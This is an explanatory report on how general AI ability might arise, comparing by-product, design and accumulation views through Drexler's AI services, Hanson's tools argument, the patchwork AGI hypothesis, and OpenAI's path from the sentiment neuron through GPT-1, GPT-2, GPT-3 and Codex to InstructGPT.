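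A question in the part on reasoning comes closer to the technical claim. It asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, which work with explicit symbols and rules, human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at half or more. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the panel of 24 researchers behind the report also wrote that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have. These gaps make up much of Voss's list, and the panel identified them after seeing language models succeed.

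But the report came out in March 2025, before the large gains of 2026. It is good evidence that the technical claim was mainstream at the time, and much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

### Adding the missing parts later

The weak version of the technical claim is that a narrow system, as first built, lacks things that general intelligence needs. Supporters of the by-product view could accept that about a language model that has only been pre-trained. Voss makes the stronger claim that developers can't add the missing parts afterwards.

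The strong version now looks doubtful. Developers can surround a model with a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. NVIDIA (2026) built one that raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The standard scaffold in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, which is a simple form of the memory Voss thought nobody could add afterward. Voss could answer that rereading notes is not learning, since the model's weights do not change. But for the forecasting question, it is enough if notes let a system do the work that people do by learning.

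This counts only partly against the design view, because somebody had to design the scaffold. NVIDIA itself concludes that system design, not just the model, made the difference. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that the way to reach AGI is to build systems around models rather than one ever larger model. It accepts that scaling works but predicts shrinking returns. That prediction fits poorly with the faster fall in loss that Cotra and Denain measured in 2026, but the case for designing the rest of the system does not depend on it.

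A missing part may also appear without anyone designing it. ARC Prize observed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes compact symbolic models of unfamiliar environments. In one puzzle it recorded the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms, and worked out which controls did what. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found the result "extraordinarily vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also notes that outsiders know little about how the system works or how robust this ability is.

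Marcus may be right that general intelligence needs symbolic models, even if nobody has to build them in. Astra's behaviour alone does not show whether OpenAI's engineers designed the ability or it came out of training on other things. If they designed it, Astra supports the design view. If it came out of training, then a part that many researchers expected to have to build arose as a by-product.

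### The aims of the laboratories

The historical claim is easier to support. Aguirre and GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, both say that AGI is the stated goal of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies have also built many of the broadest systems, and OpenAI stated its aim in its 2018 charter, before it had built its own broad systems.

DeepMind's aim of building general AI is older than the company. Goertzel recounts that he chose "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a 2005 book after discussions with several of its contributors, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Voss. OpenAI still presents its products in terms of AGI. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", although Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had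 built AGI.

Voss suggests that ambition might matter because commercial pressure pushes companies towards narrow products. For any single problem, he argues, a dedicated machine beats an equally powerful general one, so only a team unusually committed to generality would keep working on general systems. This argument is less persuasive now that a company can sell one language model for thousands of uses, but it may help explain who was willing to pay for the early work.

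Trying to build general AI has clearly not been enough to produce it. Goertzel notes that the founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s were largely trying to create human-like general intelligence, yet until very recently every AI system in practical use was narrow. Researchers in the AGI community that Goertzel helped to found also spent years on designs meant to be general, but language models came to dominate the field.

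The historical claim is also weak evidence about how general ability arises. The companies that train the most capable models have already declared AGI their goal, so one of them will probably reach human level first whether general ability comes from deliberate design or is a by-product of prediction.

### Ambition and accident

If a laboratory aims at AGI and gets there by trying next-token prediction on a huge scale, the result is less of an accident only in the sense that the laboratory intended it, since nobody designed the abilities that produced it. Drug screening is similar. A company may screen thousands of compounds for one that lowers blood pressure. If it finds one, the discovery is no accident, because the company was looking for it and had tests ready to recognise it. But nobody designed the compound to work, and the chemists may not understand why it does.

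The breadth of the result also surprised people who shared the ambition. Goertzel had worked on AGI for about two decades when he called the success of language models "a genuine black swan event". The models could do quite a few things that many experts had thought would require human-level competence overall. A "yes" to this report's question requires that well-informed people be surprised by the breadth itself, as they were here. OpenAI may have been less surprised, since it had bet on scale.

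The condition about purpose is harder to meet. It is fairer to judge a line of systems by what its makers wanted from it than by why the company exists. Judging by the company's purpose seems too strict, because it would exclude almost everything from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including AlphaFold, which had a narrow purpose of its own. Even under the fairer test, a language model that a company trains as a step towards AGI does not have a narrow purpose, however narrow its training objective is. A clear "yes" would have to come from a company that isn't pursuing AGI, or from a project inside one of these laboratories whose makers wanted only, say, a better protein model.

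## The case that broad ability adds up from many specialised systems

On both the by-product view and the design view, a single system becomes general. People who hold the accumulation view doubt that this is necessary. They think AI will do most of what people do because developers keep building specialised systems and connecting them, much as a city offers every trade although no resident knows them all. On this view, AI gains breadth gradually, without any narrow system unexpectedly becoming general.

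### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, starts from what AI companies were selling at the time, such as translation, image recognition, speech recognition and search. He calls each of these a service and expects that, as services multiply, they will form "comprehensive AI services", a collection that can do any task, including developing new services.

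The core of the argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler's argument shows that if human-level AI is possible, developers could reach it without building one general agent that improves itself. It doesn't show that such AI is possible, because he assumes the first step. He pointed to programs from 2017 that searched for better neural-network designs, but conceded that people still had to define the range of designs to search.

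Drexler separates developing a service from using it. Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads a rare kind of scan. One service works out what the hospital needs, another proposes a design, and others train, test and monitor the result. The finished scan reader contains none of these development services and never learns another job, but the collection as a whole can take on any job because those services remain available to the next customer. Drexler says that a broad, extensible and integrated collection "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence".

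Something has to send each request to the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that a service lies close to the tasks it does well. Software can measure closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

Here t is the task's vector, s is the service's vector, t · s is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |t| and |s| are their lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a simple example with one number for language and one for images, a request to describe a photograph might be (0.6, 0.8). A translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and a captioning service at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, so the request goes to the captioning service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, and Drexler cites an algorithm that could already search more than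 ten million of them in milliseconds.

He pictures each service as a tile covering part of a floor. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a service that builds new services, which is slower and more expensive than using an existing one. Each service can stay narrow as long as new ones can be built to fill the gaps.

Drexler also, in effect, disagreed with the by-product view about what hard training does. He accepted that an excellent translation system would need broad knowledge of the world, including history, psychology and chemistry, but argued that if developers optimised it strongly for quality and efficiency, it would use that knowledge only for translation. This is plausible for translation but much less so for next-token prediction, which is a far broader task.

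In 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2, Drexler wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default". He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to all of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that could mean.

### Many tools and weaker versions

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar position from the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he says the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of tools comes from the more specific ones, and he sees no reason for intelligence to differ. He says organisms and industries improve through many small changes, though academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence. He thought researchers could not yet match even an insect, whose intelligence lies largely in doing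 many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

Hanson therefore distrusted impressive demonstrations. He recalls that people in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. He believed people excited by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, were making the same mistake. He estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long.

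AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, was a small test of Hanson's view. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero replaced them with a single network that learned by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson, whom he remembered as expecting more from accumulated knowledge of each field and from special-purpose parts made by specialised companies. Hanson replied that the program was one more powerful tool, and that work as varied as the whole economy's would still need complicated combinations of tools. The evidence is limited either way, because the developers merged the parts of a Go program but the result still only played Go.

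Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whom Dafoe cites alongside Hanson, argues instead that weaker versions will precede any AI that transforms the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would already be extraordinary, and doubling in one year means growth of 100%. Christiano reasons that people will have very powerful AI, and put it to use, before they have incredibly powerful AI. He still gave a sudden jump a chance of about one in three.

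Yudkowsky objected that a weaker version may have hardly any effect. A nuclear pile just short of a self-sustaining reaction uses nearly all the same technology as one past that point, but produces little power.

Christiano's claim does not depend on specialised systems. A single line of language models also fits it well, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were weaker versions of GPT-4. He has also said he disagrees with many of Hanson's more detailed claims about systems made of many messy parts. He supports the accumulation view only in that he expects warning before AI becomes broadly capable.

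### What specialists cost

Running costs are one economic reason to use specialised systems. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the most capable general models are far too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. They add that even if the best models became much cheaper, custom models might still be slightly cheaper.

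Specialised systems are also easier to check. As Drexler points out, a developer can extensively test a stable, single-purpose product before releasing it, and can reuse parts that have already proved reliable. Independent specialised systems can also check one another's work. A general model is harder to test because nobody can list in advance everything that users will ask it to do.

The advantage of a general model is that its developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over thousands of uses. Suppose such a model already exists and a company needs one kind of task done n times. The general model costs g per task. A specialist costs F to build and test, and then s per task. The specialist is cheaper overall when

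n × (g − s) > F

Suppose F is $50,000, and processing a document costs one cent with the general model and 0.2 cents with the specialist. The specialist then saves 0.8 cents per document and pays for itself after 6.25 million documents. A bank that reads a hundred million documents a year should build one, while a law firm that reads ten thousand should use the general model.

The figures are only illustrative, but the pattern matters for human-level AI. Specialised systems have the advantage in common tasks, while much human work consists of rare ones, such as a letter to an unusual client, a fault in an old machine or a contract unlike the last fifty, and no company would pay for a separate system for each.

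Drexler's answer, in these terms, is that F will fall. If AI services could build and test a specialist for $500, it would pay for itself after 62,500 documents, and at lower prices even fairly rare tasks would justify one. This is the most important and most doubtful step in his case. A system that can build a good specialist for any job must understand the request, know enough about the job to tell good work from bad, and work out how to automate it. Drexler's own list of development tasks includes interpreting requests and modelling human concerns. He would split this work among further services, but something still has to coordinate them on jobs that are new to all of them, and whatever can do that sounds much like a general system.

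In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson defends Drexler by comparing AI systems to firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry. Most scholars no longer expect this of unregulated firms, because size also has disadvantages. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise it does better to buy, and smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks people who expect one huge AI are repeating the mistake about monopolies and, like beginners, overestimating how easy it is to build large software without much internal structure.

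The critics whom Hanson quotes think "make" is the better choice for AI. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded from deep learning that training a whole system at once works better than assembling it from designed parts. Shah expected services to come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power. But once somebody could build a single general agent, Shah expected it to outperform the services at most tasks. Another critic argued that if many services need similar abilities, merging the services would be more efficient.

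That second objection is strong by Hanson's own test. A translator, a legal assistant and a tutor all need to understand language, follow instructions and know a lot about the world. Developers who built these products separately would pay for the same abilities each time. One language model supplies them all, so in economic terms it is the kind of large, indivisible lump that Hanson thought would be unusual.

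Splitting up a job can also take time. Peter McCluskey, another commentator Hanson quotes, gave the example of curing cancer. Drexler would have people, with help from AI, divide that goal into narrower ones and check that each was acceptable. McCluskey thought this might delay a cure by hours or months, compared with a single agent pursuing the whole goal. He was not sure the delay would be long enough to push people towards the single agent, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling".

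### Specialists against generalists

Finance should favour specialists, since it has plenty of data, its own vocabulary and customers willing to pay. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) describes BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters (adjustable weights) made for the financial industry. It significantly outperformed existing models on financial tasks. But BloombergGPT, the best-known financial specialist at the time, was a general language model with extra knowledge of finance. Its developers used a mixed approach to training, and it also matched or beat other models on some general language tests. On some tasks, ChatGPT and GPT-4 outperformed models that developers had fine-tuned for those tasks, despite having no such specialisation.

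In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised mathematics systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Together they reached the silver-medal standard, although people first had to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025 general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language.

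The specialised and general approaches overlapped somewhat. AlphaProof included a pre-trained language model, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini, its general model, extra training in mathematics before the 2025 contest. Still, a general model with some extra mathematical training overtook purpose-built systems within a year.

General language models produced the 2025 results, as well as the groundbreaking mathematics that Pachocki reports from OpenAI in 2026. On the accumulation view, people would instead have expected separate programs for algebra, geometry and number theory, joined together over many years.

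Specialised systems still lead in some other fields, including protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. The strongest chess engines combine a small network that judges positions with a search through millions of positions a second. Weather agencies have also begun to use specialised networks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for instance, runs its traditional physics-based model alongside a network that learned from past weather.

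In these fields, the data are mostly coordinates, positions or measurements instead of text. Developers have either a large archive of correct answers or, in chess, a game that a program can play against itself without limit. Success is easy to score. There are also so many calculations that even a small saving on each one repays the cost of building a specialist, as in the formula above. A general model that wrote out its reasoning for every chess position would cost too much to compete, even if it judged each position well.

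Most human work lacks some of these features, so success in fields that have them all is weak evidence about the rest. The leading specialist systems have not been growing into general ones. AlphaFold 3 covers more kinds of molecule than its predecessor, but it is no better at unrelated work such as law. A general model can also use a specialist, for example by running a chess engine or sending a sequence to AlphaFold. The specialist then extends what the whole system can do without having to become general.

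### Products made of many parts

In reply, Drexler's supporters can point out that today's AI products are themselves made up of many parts. An assistant may search the web, run code, call a smaller model and start several sub-agents that each do part of the job. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that orchestration, or coordinating those components, has become central.

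Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a modern form of the accumulation view, the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people can routinely do, and argue that it may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend, and then combines the results.

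For this to work, agents need a common way to find and instruct one another, and companies have begun to publish standard protocols for doing so. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of connecting agents to matter as much as the agents' skills. If that cost stays high, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later, but if it falls almost to zero, the network could grow complex very quickly. People might also remain part of the patchwork, doing physical work or narrow expert tasks while the agents set the objectives, though Tomašev and colleagues count that as AGI only in a weaker sense.

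Under this hypothesis, human-level AI could still come as a surprise. Skills might build up slowly, but a new coordinator that was much better at dividing up work could raise the ability of the whole network at once. No single company would have built the result, so people might not recognise it immediately. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of fields.

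A patchwork of this kind would nearly count as a "yes" on the forecasting question. The makers of each part could have had a narrow purpose, and nobody would have planned the broad ability that resulted, which might well surprise informed people. But no single line of systems would lead back to a narrow beginning, so a strict judge would have to answer "no".

But the parts are often less specialised than they look. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the agents in a network may be copies of a single base model. All four agents in the financial example could be the same language model with different instructions and tools. The specialisation would then come from the scaffold, while the underlying model remained general. Without the scaffold, a developer would still have a model that could write, program and answer questions, whereas disconnecting the services that Drexler described in 2019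 would leave only separate narrow systems, such as a translator and a face recogniser.

Specialists can also form inside a single network. Drexler cites a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. Nobody gave these networks separate roles, but during training they specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning. Drexler takes this as evidence that intelligent systems naturally divide labour. The result also suggests that developers don't have to build specialists one by one, because training a single system on a single task produced them.

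Drexler conceded part of the point in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown how one general technology could provide many services. He thought this significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that a unified general system would be needlessly complex. He also observed that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can specialise a general model by fine-tuning it or giving it the right instructions.

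That reverses the order in the accumulation view, because broad ability comes first and the specialised systems are made from it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise places networks of specialised agents after AGI. In its scenario, each agent is already an AGI, and the network is a route to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people.

Drexler was largely right about how developers would organise AI systems. They divide the work, send parts of it to narrow tools, and use one component to check another. AI also helps to develop AI, as he predicted, although much of that help comes from language models. He was wrong about where the systems' breadth would come from. It has come mainly from the general model at the centre, and much less from the number of parts around it. If a system like this is the first to reach human level, whether it grew out of narrow ones will depend mostly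 on the history of that model.

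## How language models went from a narrow task to broad use

The method behind today's general models was developed between 2017 and 2021, in a series of systems that OpenAI built using a network design from Google. OpenAI's researchers recorded what they wanted from each system and sometimes what surprised them. Their admissions of surprise are easier to believe than their hypotheses, which may not have been real forecasts because researchers usually write a paper after they have the results.

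### A model of Amazon reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted software that could tell whether writing was favourable or hostile without needing many labelled examples. They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters. They chose reviews because they planned to test the model on similar text. The network had 4,096 units, each holding a number that changed after every character, and training took a month on four graphics processors. The researchers did not know whether predicting characters would teach a network anything about meaning.

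To find out, they ran sentences from film reviews through the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 numbers it produced. The classifier labelled 91.8% of the sentences correctly on a standard test. The previous best system, which combined 30 models, had scored 90.2%. With 11 labelled examples, the new method matched an older system that had used 6,920.

The classifier relied on surprisingly few of the units, and a single unit held nearly all the information about sentiment. On film reviews from IMDB, that unit alone gave an accuracy of 92.30%, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the model wrote glowing reviews, and at a negative value it mostly wrote complaints.

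In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI researchers wrote that they were "very surprised" that predicting characters had taught a model the concept of sentiment. But they had set out to see whether prediction would produce useful representations as a side effect, and part of their surprise was at finding one so neatly in one place.

The model's new skill also depended closely on its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, it did slightly worse than a linear classifier using only short word sequences, and it was poor at judging how closely related two descriptions of pictures or videos were. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect much more from a model trained only on product reviews, and suggested training on a wider mix of text.

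### A network design for translation

Two months later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a better network for machine translation. The review model read one character at a time and had to store everything it kept from the text in its 4,096 numbers. For each word, a transformer instead calculates how relevant every other available word is and combines information directly from those words, weighted by relevance. During training it can do this for all the words in a text at once, so developers can spread the work over many processors.

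Translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a system's output matches translations by people. The transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best. It scored 41.8 on English-to-French after training for three and a half days on eight processors.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested the transformer on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), and it did well. They evidently expected the design to be useful beyond translation, at least for language. Other developers later reused the design, but not the trained models, which could only translate. The transformer is therefore a weak example of a narrow system that became general.

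### GPT-1

In June 2018 OpenAI combined the transformer with the idea behind the review model. Its first GPT, or "generative pre-trained transformer", had about 117 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. OpenAI said the project followed from its work on sentiment.

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues already wanted a "universal representation" that would transfer to a wide range of tasks with little adaptation. After pre-training the model, they rewrote each task as a single string of text and fine-tuned the model separately for each task. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question with each possible answer in turn and had the model score each string.

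GPT-1 beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 datasets. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the previous best, and correctly answered 59.0% of questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, up from 53.3%. Pre-training accounted for much of this performance. When the researchers trained the same network only on the tasks, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. On sentiment, though, GPT-1 scored 91.3%, while a network of the same type as the review model scored 93.2%.

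The researchers also found that the model could begin to do some tasks before any fine-tuning. They added "very" to the end of a film review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. The more probable word was correct about 80% of the time. Their explanation was that the model learns such tasks because they help it predict text, which is the central claim of the by-product view. OpenAI wrote that the whole approach worked "surprisingly well", but broad use had been the plan, and the surprise was how well it worked.

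### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. The researchers found pages worth reading by following links from the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from users.

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described current AI systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and said they wanted to move towards more general ones. They expressed the difference as a matter of probability. A system for one task estimates

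p(output | input)

while a general system has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

because the same input can call for different outputs. An English paragraph might need a translation, a summary or an answer to a question about it. Earlier researchers had often built the choice of task into the network or the training method. But people can also state the task in words, so a model that predicts text can read it as part of the input.

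The researchers then argued that prediction could, in principle, teach such a model everything that ordinary training on labelled examples would. Suppose a text consists of the instruction "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation. Ordinary training scores the model only on the French sentence, while next-token prediction scores it on the whole text. A model that predicts the whole text as well as possible must also predict the French part as well as possible. In practice, training may not get anywhere near that point. In the researchers' small-scale trials, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labelled examples.

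They speculated that a large enough model would begin to pick up the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, and tested GPT-2 on several without any fine-tuning. The results were mixed:

- **Reading comprehension.** GPT-2 scored 55 on a test of questions about a passage, level with or better than three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. People score 89.
- **Ambiguous pronouns.** It resolved 70.7% of a set of 273 puzzles that require common sense, up from a previous best of 63.7%.
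- **Summaries.** When the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, GPT-2 wrote something like a summary. It scored only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the article.
- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% correctly.

GPT-2's ability to translate surprised the researchers because they had removed non-English web pages from its training data. It still scored 11.5 BLEU translating French to English, better than several earlier systems that had learned without translated examples. The researchers searched the training data and found only about 10 megabytes of French, one part in 4,000. Some of it was in English pages that quoted and explained a French phrase.

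This is good evidence that GPT-2 learned to translate without being designed to, but it translated poorly. From French to English, it scored well below the best unsupervised system, which scored 33.5. From English to French, it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. The original transformer had scored 41.8 on the same test. The researchers had predicted that the model would learn many tasks, but they were surprised that it learned this one from so little French.

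### GPT-3

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), GPT-3 was trained on web pages, Wikipedia and books, whereas GPT-1 was trained only on books and GPT-2 only on web pages. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts GPT-3's training text at 300 billion tokens.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to get rid of fine-tuning, which typically needed thousands of labelled examples for every new task. People can often do a new task after seeing an instruction or a couple of examples, and the researchers hoped language systems would someday have the same "fluidity and generality". They relied on in-context learning, in which the user puts examples of a task in the prompt. If a prompt lists several English words with their French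 translations and ends with an untranslated English word, the most likely continuation is its French translation. The model's weights do not change, so it keeps nothing once the prompt is gone.

GPT-3's prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. On a general-knowledge quiz, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best fine-tuned models that also answered from memory. On the reading test where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 85. It could do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words, and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. But it still struggled with some tests, including ones where it had to judge whether one statement followed from another.

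In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen calls this learning from examples "unpredicted" and says OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for it in any way. That is right about the training, which was plain next-token prediction, but less accurate about what OpenAI expected. OpenAI had already put example translations in GPT-2's prompts, and Brown and colleagues write that they trained GPT-3 to test whether the ability would grow with size. They also trained seven smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, and found fairly smooth improvement on most tasks as size increased.

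People outside the company were more surprised. Branwen had expected returns to start diminishing at around 100 billion parameters and thought most people were surprised when they did not.

### Codex

OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-3 to write code, but its researchers found that the model could write simple Python programs from a description in words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) called this ability rudimentary but exciting, and it led them to build a specialised model called Codex. They further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

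Researchers tested Codex on 164 new programming problems, running each program it wrote to see whether it worked. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised the figure to 37.7%.

Codex did much better with more attempts. To measure this, the researchers had it write n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that worked. The chance that at least one of k programs picked from these works is

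pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 10 of the 200 programs work, for example, the chance is 5% with one attempt but about 41% with ten. Averaged over all the problems, Codex's score with 100 attempts was 70.2%. It could often write a working program but could not do so reliably.

Codex shows how quickly developers can start training for an ability that first appeared by accident. GPT-3 was too weak at coding to solve a single problem on the new test, but its limited ability gave OpenAI the idea of training a model to write code. A version of Codex soon powered GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.

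One result from the Codex project counts against the by-product view. Chen and colleagues expected a model already trained on English text to become better at programming than one trained only on code. Starting from a GPT model made training faster, but the finished model was no better, perhaps, they thought, because they had so much code to train on. OpenAI had seen from GPT-3, which was trained on general text, that code was worth trying, but most of Codex's ability came from training on code.

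### Whether text prediction was ever narrow

People who call these models narrow in origin can point to their single training objective. Nobody told GPT-2 to translate, summarise or answer questions during its training, and even its makers did not know everything it had learned.

Jason Wei takes the opposite view in *Intuitions on language models*, a 2024 slide presentation that calls next-word prediction on large data "massively multi-task learning". Wei gives sentences whose last word depends on a particular skill. "The capital of Azerbaijan is" tests knowledge, and "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is" tests translation. A film review that describes being on the edge of one's seat and ends "The movie was" tests sentiment, and an answer key that begins "3 + 8 + 4 =" tests arithmetic. Wei thinks there are millions more such tasks.

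Almost any activity can be divided into many tasks. A chess program handles openings, endgames and sacrifices, but those skills are useful only in chess, and nobody calls the program general. Text includes tasks that are useful on their own, such as translation, arithmetic and judging sentiment, and people had built separate products for these long before GPT-2. A more serious problem is that many of the tasks in text are trivial or hopeless. Wei's own examples include predicting a comma after a name. A model also won't necessarily learn a task well because it appears in the data. GPT-2, for example, scored 4.1% on factual questions.

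The experiments mostly support Wei. The review model and GPT-2 had nearly the same objective, but only GPT-2, which was trained on varied data, could do many kinds of task. GPT-2 was also much larger and used a different design, so Codex offers a better comparison. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of the programming problems, while the same kind of model solved 28.8% of them after training on code, still by predicting the next token. GPT-J, a smaller model from outside OpenAI, solved 11.4% after training on a general mix of text that included 8% code. The breadth of the data seems to have mattered much more than the narrowness of the objective.

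Supporters of a narrow origin can still reasonably reply that some of GPT-3's skills do not seem to come directly from the data. Brown and colleagues designed several of their tests, such as unscrambling words, so that the training text was unlikely to contain them. They left open whether GPT-3 worked out these tasks from the prompt or only recognised patterns it had met in training. If it worked them out, it had gone beyond the tasks in its data, but if it only recognised patterns, Wei's description covers these tasks too.

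Next-token prediction was therefore a narrow way to score a model, but it stopped being a narrow task once the data covered most human subjects. The table shows which of the four senses of "narrow" apply to each system.

| System | Objective | Data | Intended use | Makers' ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review model (2017) | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Fairly broad |
| Transformer (2017) | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Fairly narrow |
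| GPT-1 (2018) | Narrow | Fairly narrow | Broad | Broad |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Codex (2021) | Narrow | Mostly narrow | Narrow | Broad |

Some of these labels are debatable. The makers of the review model wanted a sentiment classifier but also hoped to find a general way of learning from unlabelled data. Codex was a narrow product from a company with a very broad aim. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted a dataset "as large and diverse" as possible so that it would contain demonstrations of many tasks, and they avoided choosing text to suit any particular one. They arguably designed GPT-2's breadth, even though nobody designed its individual skills.

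### When breadth stopped being a surprise

By February 2019, OpenAI had come to expect language models to handle a broad range of tasks, though it could not predict all of them. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it described question answering, summarising and translation as parts of general language modelling and expected performance on them to improve with more computing power and data. It also predicted writing assistants and more capable chatbots, but it did not list programming, which became one of the most important uses.

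Most other informed people took longer. GPT-2's results were easy to dismiss because its makers said its performance without fine-tuning was far from usable. GPT-3 was much harder to dismiss, and outside developers could try it from June 2020. It is therefore reasonable to say that by the end of 2020, a well-informed person should have expected the next large language model to be broad. Many people did not notice until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after the evidence became public.

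This makes it hard to count language models as a clear "yes" on the forecasting question. If the line begins with GPT-1, its breadth surprised many people, but its makers had built it for wide use. If it begins with the review model, the purpose was narrow enough, but the connection to GPT-1 is weak. GPT-1 reused the idea of learning from prediction but not the review model's network design, weights or data.

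### Breadth becomes the aim

After GPT-3, developers began training models directly for general usefulness. GPT-3 was good at continuing a text, but it often failed to do what a user asked. Given a question, it might respond with more questions, because questions often come in lists. In 2021, Wei and other researchers at Google fine-tuned a language model on more than 60 datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. The model got better at following instructions for kinds of tasks they had left out of the training.

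OpenAI went further in early 2022 with InstructGPT, which combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI had collected a wide range of requests because it wanted one assistant that could handle them all. It later trained ChatGPT with a similar method.

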